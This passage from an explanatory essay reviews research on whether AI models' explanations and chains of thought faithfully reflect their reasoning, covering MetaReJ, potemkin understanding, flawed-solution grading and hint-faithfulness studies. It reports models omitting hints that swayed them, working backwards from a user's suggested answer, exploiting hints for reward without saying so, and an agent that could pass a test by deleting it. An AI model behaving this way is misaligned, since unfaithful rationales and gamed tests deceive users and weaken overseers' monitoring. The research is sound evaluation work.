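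A programmer can use this check on ordinary bugs as well as famous open problems. A bug that appeared this week in private code has no published fix, so the model can't have memorised one. But the model may well have seen hundreds of similar bugs, and "this variable might be null" is a good guess about many programs. An explanation of which input makes this variable null, and where the program goes wrong as a result, is much harder to get from memory.

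## Asking again about a changed problem

A student can memorise an explanation for an oral exam, but the examiner can change the problem. Someone who knows why a fix works can usually say when it would stop working. Changing the problem can expose a memorised answer, and also show whether a model's explanations are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model has told the owner of the flat tyre that a thorn pierced the tube, and that the new tube will last because the thorn is gone. If the owner asks about the same puncture on the back wheel instead of the front, the explanation should stay the same, because the change doesn't affect the cause. If the owner asks about a tube with two small slits side by side, the explanation should change. Slits like these usually mean that the wheel hit a kerb and the rim pinched the tube. Removing a thorn wouldn't prevent that, but pumping the tyre harder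 might. A model that still gives the thorn explanation for the slits hasn't connected it to the facts that make it true.

### How MetaReJ questions a model

Nguyen Tung and colleagues built MetaReJ to do something similar with software bugs. The tool starts with a buggy program, a model's patch and the model's explanation, and it doesn't need a known correct fix.

MetaReJ first creates two kinds of variants of the buggy program. *Equivalent* variants look different but behave the same, so they have the same bug, while *non-equivalent* variants behave differently. For JacksonCore-8, where a function could return null instead of text, one equivalent variant nested the function's checks inside one another, and one non-equivalent variant changed a "greater than or equal to" sign to "greater than". MetaReJ runs the existing tests on the variants and keeps an equivalent one only if it fails the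 same tests as the original, and a non-equivalent one only if it fails different tests. It then picks five dissimilar variants of each kind.

Next, MetaReJ shows the model each variant, together with the patch the model wrote for the original program, and asks how to fix the variant. It then asks the same model whether each new explanation applies to the original program, with "Yes", "No" and "Not Sure" as the possible answers. The correct answer is "Yes" for explanations of the equivalent variants, because they have the same bug, and "No" for the others.

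An expected answer earns a penalty $p$ of 0, the opposite answer earns 1, and "Not Sure" earns 0.5. With $N$ variants of each kind, the *violation score* is the average penalty:

$$V = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\text{equivalent}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j^{\text{non-equivalent}}\right)$$

Suppose the model answers "No" twice, "Not Sure" once and "Yes" twice about the five equivalent variants, for a penalty of 2.5. It answers "Yes" three times and "No" twice about the five non-equivalent ones, which adds 3. The violation score is (2 + 0.5 + 3) / 10 = 0.55. MetaReJ flags an explanation as incorrect when the score is above 0.5, so it would flag this one.

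In the JacksonCore-8 example, ThinkRepair had given a wrong explanation, and it then gave the opposite of the expected answer for both variants. ReInFix had correctly explained the missing null check, and it gave the expected answer for both.

MetaReJ's threshold would not flag a model that always gave the same answer, regardless of the question. Whether that answer was "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure", the model would be right about every equivalent variant and wrong about every non-equivalent one, so it would score exactly 0.5.

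"No" may not always be the right answer for a non-equivalent variant, either. Changing the sign in JacksonCore-8 adds a fault, but the original fault remains because the function can still return null. A good explanation of how to fix the variant might mention both faults, and part of it would then apply to the original program. Checking that the variant fails different tests doesn't rule this out.

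### How well MetaReJ finds wrong explanations

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tried MetaReJ on their 1,756 labelled explanations, most of which were incorrect. Precision here is the share of flagged explanations that really were incorrect, and recall is the share of incorrect explanations that MetaReJ flagged. They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both kinds of mistake:

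$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of incorrect explanations that were flagged, $FP$ the number of correct ones that were flagged, $TN$ the number of correct ones that were not flagged, and $FN$ the number of incorrect ones that were not flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

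| System | All explanations: share incorrect | Precision | Recall | MCC | Unflagged explanations: share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.34 | about 72% |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.43 | about 42% |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 | about 50% |

The detector's high precision is less impressive for ThinkRepair, where flagging every explanation would give 0.875, than for ReInFix, where it would give only 0.57. (MORepair's 0.91 doesn't fit the paper's other figures, which imply about 0.86.) On the paper's own scale for interpreting MCC, the values for ThinkRepair and MORepair are "weak" and the value for ReInFix is "moderate".

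A flag is therefore a fairly good reason to distrust an explanation. Passing the examination is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, since about half of the MORepair explanations that passed were still wrong.

MetaReJ did much better than SelfCheckGPT, an existing method that asks the same question several times and looks for disagreement between the answers. SelfCheckGPT's MCC was between 0.05 and 0.17. Giving it the rewritten programs didn't help much, and its MCC became negative for two of the three systems. So changing the problem isn't enough by itself, and much of MetaReJ's advantage seems to come from asking whether the new explanation fits the old problem. MetaReJ also needs both kinds of variant, since its MCC was never above 0.23 with only one.

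### Models that are consistently wrong

MetaReJ looks for contradictions, so it can't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time, which Nguyen Tung and colleagues call a "stubborn" model. They found that this was the most common reason for missing an incorrect explanation.

One example is Lang-12, a function that never checks whether the caller's list of characters is empty or null. ThinkRepair wrongly attributed the bug to a condition on two numbers, `start` and `end`. When MetaReJ presented an equivalent variant with some of the code rearranged, ThinkRepair attributed the bug to the same condition and labeled its explanation as applicable to the original. For a non-equivalent variant without the condition, ThinkRepair gave a different explanation and labeled it as not applicable to the original. Both outputs matched MetaReJ's expected results, even though the original explanation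 was false.

A student with a clear but mistaken theory could pass an oral examination in the same way if the examiner didn't know the subject. MetaReJ has the same limitation as that examiner, because developers would use it on new bugs for which nobody has written the correct patch. In the tyre example, a model might attribute every hole in a tube to a thorn. It would then attribute the two slits to a thorn as well, and would be consistent in answering that this explanation applies to the original puncture. The owner would notice the mistake, but only by knowing what causes such slits.

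### Defining a concept and then using it

Examiners also ask students to define something and then use the definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested seven models this way in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The title refers to Potemkin villages, supposedly façades built to look like real settlements.

The researchers argue that examinations work for people because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. A model may misunderstand in ways that people don't, so it could answer the keystone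 questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. They call those other questions *potemkins*.

The researchers used definitions as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly, adjusted for guessing:

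$$\text{potemkin rate} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy from guessing}}$$

A model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, so for those questions the formula doubles the error rate. It doesn't adjust the rate for the other tasks.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets extra constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
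| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, the model said it didn't.

#### Objections to the potemkin rate

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that plenty of people can recite a definition without being able to apply it. This is a serious problem for the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, because its argument depends on people not doing that. They didn't give the tasks to people for comparison. They reply that the tasks aren't too hard for people, but their only support is examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make.

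Another complaint in the post is that doubling the error rate makes the numbers look bigger. The researchers explain the doubling openly, and it is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but anyone who reads 0.55 as "wrong more than half the time" will be badly misled.

The researchers themselves raise another objection, that a definition is too weak a keystone. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understood it. So the researchers also tried requiring some correct yes-or-no answers, and found that models that met this requirement were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. But that seems to mean getting all ten right, which is a high standard. A model that was right 90% of the time on each question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

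Some errors may have little to do with the concept. For game theory, a model might have to invent a payoff table with exactly three outcomes of a certain kind and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks, perhaps because they couldn't satisfy every constraint at once. The psychology questions asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias. The researchers took the majority view of three experts as the right answer, but people may disagree about a short post.

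The researchers also asked models to write examples and counterexamples of each concept and then to judge them in a separate conversation. DeepSeek-R1's judgments contradicted its earlier answers only about 2% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about a quarter of the yes-or-no questions and half of the editing tasks. The tasks differ somewhat, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

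These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on newer ones. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a related gap in reasoning about what other people know and believe. The models it tested did worse when they had to apply this knowledge than when they were asked for it directly, though the gap varied by model and task. Better prompts or further training closed part of the gap, so failing to apply an idea doesn't always mean that a model lacks it.

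### Judging a solution by its answer

MetaReJ uses the model both to write explanations and to judge them. Nguyen Tung and colleagues assume that judging an explanation is no harder than producing a correct one. In their data, when a model had explained a bug correctly, it also gave the expected follow-up answers about 90% of the time. But evidence from mathematics suggests that models can be much worse at judging reasoning than at solving problems.

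*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) took maths problems with sound solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the right answer. It removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument instead. The resulting 1,001 flawed solutions make up the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset. If the question isn't missing a fact, a grader who solves the problem and checks only that the answers match will pass the flawed solution.

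Nine reasoning models and 195 people solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a grade as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
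| Grade a flawed solution with the right answer (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest. The paper's abstract gives a low of 52%, which appears to be GPT-5's score of 51.6%, although o1 scored much lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9%, so at least two recent models scored higher than people did.

The comparison with people is less exact than it appears, because the human graders worked only on the easier, school-level problems. They also took marks off 17% of the sound solutions, and a grader who deducts marks freely will catch more flaws even without understanding them.

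#### Circular arguments and missing steps

Circular arguments are restatements, and the models caught most of them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model grader to spot restatements. GPT-6 Astra missed one in a problem where Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted that there must be 20 trucks. Astra gave it full marks and wrote that it contained the equivalent of the equation $t + 2t = 60$. Sun and colleagues object that the solution never gives this equation. It does include the statement that 20, together with its double, completes the set of 60, so Astra's reading has some basis. But the reading is generous, because that statement confirms the answer without showing how to find it.

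The models did worst when a step was missing. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculated that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected the missing step but excused it, writing that the student had "internally used the 15-mile information".

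It's debatable whether leaving out such an easy subtraction is a flaw. The grading instructions warned against logical leaps, but none of their six examples lost marks for a missing step. People also scored close to chance on these solutions, so the instructions may be partly responsible. But filling in gaps is risky when a model grades explanations. If the model can supply the causal link between a thorn and a flat tyre, it may give credit to an explanation that leaves that link out.

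#### Evidence that the answer sways the verdict

Sun and colleagues argue that seeing the answer they expect biases models. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. To test this, the researchers used four models whose internal workings they could access. They added 1 to the final answer of flawed solutions that the models had accepted, leaving the steps unchanged. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of the altered solutions.

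This confirms that the answer affected the verdict, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the steps. A grader who read every step and missed the flaw should also reject the solution once its answer is wrong. The same limitation applies to the finding that models are less accurate on flawed solutions with right answers than on those with wrong answers. It shows how much the models depend on a wrong answer to catch a bad solution, and how unreliable they are when the answer is right.

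This is another reason to have a model grade an explanation before telling it whether the patch passed its tests.

### What consistent answers can establish

If a model says that the thorn explanation applies to a tube with two slits, and also that a thorn couldn't have made those slits, at least one of those answers is wrong. The original explanation may still be correct. MetaReJ flagged between 9% and 28% of the correct explanations, depending on the system, because the model answered the follow-up questions incorrectly. A contradiction is therefore a reason to check the explanation more closely, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

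Consistent answers show that the model's explanations are compatible with one another, but not that they are true, as with Lang-12, or that the model worked them out. Repair guides describe the two slits as well as the thorn, so a model could recall the right explanation for each.

The owner can learn more from a change that guides are unlikely to cover and whose effect is clear. Suppose the thorn is still in the tyre next to the valve, but the hole in the tube is on the opposite side of the wheel. The thorn can't have made that hole. If the model still gives the thorn as the cause, it is wrong, even if it has consistently given that answer. If its answer is now to feel inside the tyre opposite the valve, a relevant fact has changed its conclusion, as the working definition of reasoning requires. The owner could then change the bicycle's colour in the question, which should not affect the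 answer. One good pair of answers might be luck, but it would be hard to answer correctly through a dozen such changes using stock advice alone.

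## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Suppose the owner of the flat tyre mentions that a friend suspects a thorn. The model replies that the hole in the tube lines up with a thorn in the tread, so the thorn must have made it. This explanation may be correct, but the model may have chosen the thorn because of the friend's remark and added the hole's position as a justification. To find out which reasons produced an answer, researchers have planted hints, altered the written steps, and looked inside the network.

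### Reasons written before and after the answer

A model can use a chain of thought to produce its answer because it writes the chain of thought first, but an explanation requested afterwards can't have contributed to that answer.

An explanation given after the answer could still accurately describe how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues point out that a model recreates the same internal states each time it processes the same text, so the relevant information may be available when the user asks for an explanation. But the model may not use that information when it writes the explanation.

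In the addition example, the stated reasons apparently didn't produce the answer. Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer in one word, so it wrote no working before giving 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which isn't how it had added the numbers.

This evidence bears on explanations written after the answer, such as GPT-4o's explanations of its yes-or-no answers about recipes, but not on chains of thought. Most of the other tests concern chains of thought, and their results may not apply to explanations written afterwards.

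### Planting a hint

One way to test a chain of thought is to add a hint to the question that points towards a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint among its reasons.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models' stated reasons produced their answers. They arranged the example questions so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

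In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long rationale can still omit what influenced the answer.

Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained networks anyone can run. Across 498 multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the models acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answer ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low rates from 2025 therefore don't hold for every model. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

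These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For "consistency" hints, which suggest that the model has already chosen a certain answer, *Lie to Me* gives a rate of 35.5%. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that in 72.2% of cases, models acknowledged these hints in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. The two papers count slightly different sets of cases, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that a model can write "I apparently chose B before, but let me check" without admitting that this influenced it. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

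Whether readers see an acknowledgement also depends on which text they read. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the working, so this gap doesn't show that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, as Young suggests. The omission still affects ordinary users because, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publicly reveal the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

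*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. In the tyre example, the friend's remark might prompt the model to compare the hole with the position of the thorn, and that comparison might then determine the answer. A rationale that described only the comparison would be incomplete but true. If the model would have blamed the thorn wherever the hole was, the same rationale would be misleading. Checking whether the rationale mentions the friend can't distinguish these cases.

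The owner can do a simple version of this test by asking the question in separate conversations, with and without the friend's opinion. The owner should ideally repeat this several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance. If the diagnosis tends to follow the friend's opinion and the rationale never mentions that opinion, the rationale has left out something important.

### Reversing the question

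Planted hints are artificial, so the results may not generalize to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the comparison reversed.

One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, with the rationale that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, with the rationale that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Someone who saw only one of these rationales might find it convincing.

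The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and its errors fitted a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a chain of thought of limited length.

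The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledged only 25% of influential hints. The two results are compatible because the hint study counted only cases where a hint had demonstrably swayed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all the pairs, including the many where the model had no reason to go wrong. Their test would also miss a model that reached consistent answers for reasons it didn't state.

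Some of the contradictions may arise because changing the wording leads a model to recall different facts, in which case its stated reasons could still have produced its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain all of the contradictions, partly because they found signs of the leaning inside a model before it began its chain of thought.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

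Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer each time. They wanted to find *post-hoc* reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already settled, even if the reasoning comes before the answer on the page.

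The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Without a chain of thought, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have relied on the text mainly for problems it couldn't otherwise solve.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's working. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

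#### Scoring each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a score for the effect of a single step. The current version of their paper includes models from 2026. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask the model for its final answer straight afterwards, and measure how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) of a step $s$ is the average size of the two changes:

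$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.26 when they are not. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.03. The second measurement is necessary because if an earlier step contains the same information, changing only one of them would have little effect.

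Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little effect "decorative". On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Some of these steps looked like checks of earlier work. In one example, the researchers changed the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

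The score probably exaggerates how much of the text has no effect on the answer, because the researchers ask for the final answer right after each step. Early in a long calculation, the model may not be able to reach the answer yet, whether or not the step is right. An early step would then score close to zero even if every later step depended on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

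Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps reduced it quickly. The first result shows that the model didn't need to reread the low-scoring steps. But it may have needed to write them first to reach results in the remaining steps.

A further experiment does address that by training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened chains of thought. The model then wrote shorter chains with the same accuracy of 88% on the maths problems. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but its table shows a fall from 732 tokens to 488, which is a third. At least a third of the text therefore seems to have been unnecessary, though a reader would have trouble telling which parts, because people did badly at identifying the sentences that mattered.

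### Training on the wrong steps

If a chain of thought helps because of its content, a model trained on irrelevant chains should do worse. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, the models wrote a record of a search in the format of the standard A* algorithm. A program could check every line of this record, which is rarely possible with a chain of thought in English.

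Models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found a correct path. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to its maze. These models did about as well as the others, and often better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Extra training that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate but didn't consistently make their records more valid.

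In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, compares such text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The article also mentions New York University research in which strings of dots could replace a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues had also tried dots and found that they didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because a model has to be trained to use them.

The maze experiment shows that the text a model writes before an answer can help without being true or relevant. It doesn't show that the text usually works this way in models that have learned from human explanations. The maze models weren't trained on English, and training on swapped records didn't teach them to connect a record with its maze.

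Levy and colleagues regard the text before an answer as the *state* of a computation, which the model needs to continue in its next run, rather than a record of what the last run did. This state can leave out a lot. In their Catalan example, a program could work out two numbers in each run and write down only the second, so its notes would read 1, 5, 42. Each number would be correct and the program might need all of them, but half of the intermediate results would be missing. Editing the notes could show that the program used the 5 but couldn't reveal the missing 14.

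### Changing a step inside the network

So far, the evidence mostly counts against taking chains of thought literally. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* provides some of the clearest evidence for doing so. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) call a step *load-bearing* if the answer depends on its content.

Their problems involved following a chain of two to six facts about made-up names. Suppose Grunkum's teacher is Velto and Velto's neighbour is Parsim. The model has to find the neighbour of Grunkum's teacher, writing "Step 1: Velto" and "Step 2: Parsim" before it answers. Since the names are invented, it can't have memorised the answer.

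For each step, the researchers prepared a second version of the facts in which that step led to a different name. In this example, Grunkum's teacher might be Dralin, whose neighbour is Ostrel. They ran the model on the second version and copied its internal activity at the point where it wrote "Dralin". They then inserted this activity into the original problem where the model had written "Velto", leaving the text unchanged. If the model was using the step, its answer should change from Parsim to Ostrel. This is a demanding test because damaging the computation might change the answer, but would be unlikely to change it to Ostrel.

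The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model that processes text in 36 successive layers.

| Intervention | Changed the answer to the predicted name |
|---|---|
| Activity inserted at the stated step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Activity inserted at the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same activity inserted at a random place | 8.9% to 12.5% |
| Activity changed at the original fact in the question | 83% |
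| Name edited in the written step | 88.2% |

The first figure comes from 851 interventions. The answer changed almost as often as when the researchers altered the original fact, so the model got most of the relevant information from its written step. As expected, inserting the activity after the model had given its answer never had an effect.

These results count against the view that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer, because the names in the steps affected the answer as a reader would expect. But the experiment doesn't show how the model found each name. As Levy and colleagues suggest, the answer could depend on the text even if the text leaves out part of the process.

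#### Why editing the text has a larger effect

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two methods on the same steps and found that editing the text changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than inserting activity at layer 8. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their steps. An edit puts a new name in the text, and the model may use that name even if it would otherwise have reached the answer another way.

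Part of the gap may instead come from the limits of the internal method. Inserting activity at layer 8 leaves the original name in the text and in the earlier layers, where later computation can still use it. The researchers also had to cut off part of the inserted activity when the two names differed in length. The true figure may therefore lie between the two figures. The researchers treat layer 8 as their main result because activity as early as layer 4 still largely represents the word itself, so replacing it is close to editing the text.

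#### How far the result extends

The task made it likely that the written steps would affect the answer. The model had to combine several unfamiliar facts and was instructed to write down each intermediate name. The researchers also used only runs in which it got the answer right and followed the format exactly. But a model diagnosing a flat tyre may be able to give the usual answer before it writes any steps, much as Lanham and colleagues' model could with the easy science questions.

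The result held only partly for a smaller model from the same family. With Qwen3-1.7B, the answer changed to the predicted name only 54.8% of the time, and the rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two steps to 29.7% on those with six. With Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of steps. Larger models might depend on their steps even more, or they might do more of the reasoning without writing it down. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks tested, so it would be risky to extrapolate from two small models.

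#### A step that matters but misleads

An answer can depend on a step in the stated reasoning even when that step gives the wrong impression of where the answer came from. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The researchers looked inside the model and could see that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get the 0.8.

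If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6 in the text, the model would probably have answered 3. The step would have passed a test of whether it affected the answer, even though the hint had produced the step. A good test of a rationale therefore has to check both whether the model used the important steps and where they came from.

### What unfaithful text can still reveal

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring a model if it is a reasonably good guide to the behaviour the reader is worried about, even if it doesn't perfectly mirror the internal computation. If a coding agent writes that it could get past a failing test by deleting the test, a supervisor has good reason to inspect the patch, whatever else the agent has left out.

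This argument is strongest when a model can't do a task without writing its working down, because the text must then contain something the model needs. It is weaker for influences that require no working, such as a friend's opinion about a tyre. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A supervisor should take a worrying remark in a chain of thought seriously, but can't conclude much from the absence of one.

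## How far a rationale is evidence of reasoning

A worrying remark in a chain of thought is useful because a well-behaved model would be unlikely to write it. More generally, an observation favours a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation $E$ favours a claim $H$:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

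You multiply the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the ratio to get the new odds, so an observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Working out the ratio for repairs

Chen and colleagues described gpt-3.5-turbo's 249 attempted repairs in enough detail to calculate some ratios. For these ratios, the claim is that the patch is correct, which was true of 39 attempts and false of 210.

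| What the grader observes | Among 39 correct patches | Among 210 wrong patches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch comes with an analysis | 39 (100%) | 210 (100%) | 1 |
| The analysis is correct | 35 (90%) | 31 (15%) | 6.1 |
| The analysis is partly correct | 3 (8%) | 50 (24%) | 0.32 |
| The analysis is incorrect | 1 (3%) | 129 (61%) | 0.04 |

The researchers told the model to analyse the problem every time, so the presence of an analysis is no evidence that the patch works. A correct analysis, however, is fairly good evidence. Before anyone reads the analysis, the odds that the patch is correct are 39 to 210, or a 16% chance. A correct analysis multiplies those odds by 6.1, which raises them to 35 to 31, or a 53% chance.

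An incorrect analysis is even stronger evidence that a patch doesn't work, because it divides the odds that the patch works by about 24. That figure depends on a single patch that worked despite an incorrect analysis, and a second one would have halved it. Still, checking the analysis seems more useful for rejecting patches than for accepting them.

Easy bugs could produce some of this pattern. The paper's table separates bugs that need a change in one place from those that need changes in several. The ratio for a correct analysis is between 5 and 7 in every group, so that difference doesn't explain the result, but others might. The 249 attempts also covered only 53 bugs.

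The ratio of 6 applies to analyses checked by people who could consult the developers' own fixes. Simpler checks may provide much weaker evidence. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports one such check, whether each rationale mentioned the target that the repair system had recorded for its fix. The rationale did so in 37 of 47 successful repairs and 91 of 158 unsuccessful ones, a ratio of only 1.4. Repairs whose rationale mentioned the target succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 23% for all repairs.

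### From correct patches to reasoning

These ratios concern whether a patch is correct. A correct patch doesn't show that the model reasoned, because it could have memorized both the patch and the analysis.

A rationale is evidence of reasoning to the extent that a model that reasons is more likely to write it than one that doesn't. Suppose a model that works out causes explains an ordinary puncture correctly 95% of the time, and a model that repeats stock advice does so 90% of the time, because stock advice is usually right. A correct explanation is then very weak evidence of reasoning, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

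Now suppose the owner says the hole is on the opposite side of the wheel from the thorn. If the first model still explains the puncture correctly 80% of the time, but the second only 10% of the time, the ratio is 8. These figures are invented, but they show why a plain answer to an unfamiliar question can be better evidence of reasoning than an eloquent answer to a familiar one.

Two such answers would give a combined ratio of 64 if they were independent, meaning that getting one right made neither kind of model more likely to get the other right. They probably wouldn't be, since a forum post that covered one change might also cover the other, so the owner should choose largely unrelated changes.

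### Rationales for right and wrong answers

Rationales can help a reader judge a model's answers only if those for right answers differ from those for wrong ones. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, found a measurable difference. He had DeepSeek-R1 sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories into four topics, and short descriptions into 15 types, such as albums and companies. The model explained each answer, and it correctly classified 96.5% of the reviews, 84.7% of the news stories and 96.9% of the descriptions.

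Patil then trained simple classifiers that add up a weight for each word or pair of words, so that anyone can see what counts for or against a label. In a film review, "wonderful" might count for "positive" and "dull" against it. For each text, he took up to five of the strongest cues on each side and measured how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the averages for one of his two kinds of classifier:

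| Texts | Supporting cues mentioned: right answers | Supporting cues mentioned: wrong answers | Contradicting cues mentioned: right answers | Contradicting cues mentioned: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News stories | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

The pattern was the same with the other kind of classifier, and with three or seven cues instead of five. Patil concludes that the explanations reflect evidence in the text and aren't purely made up afterwards.

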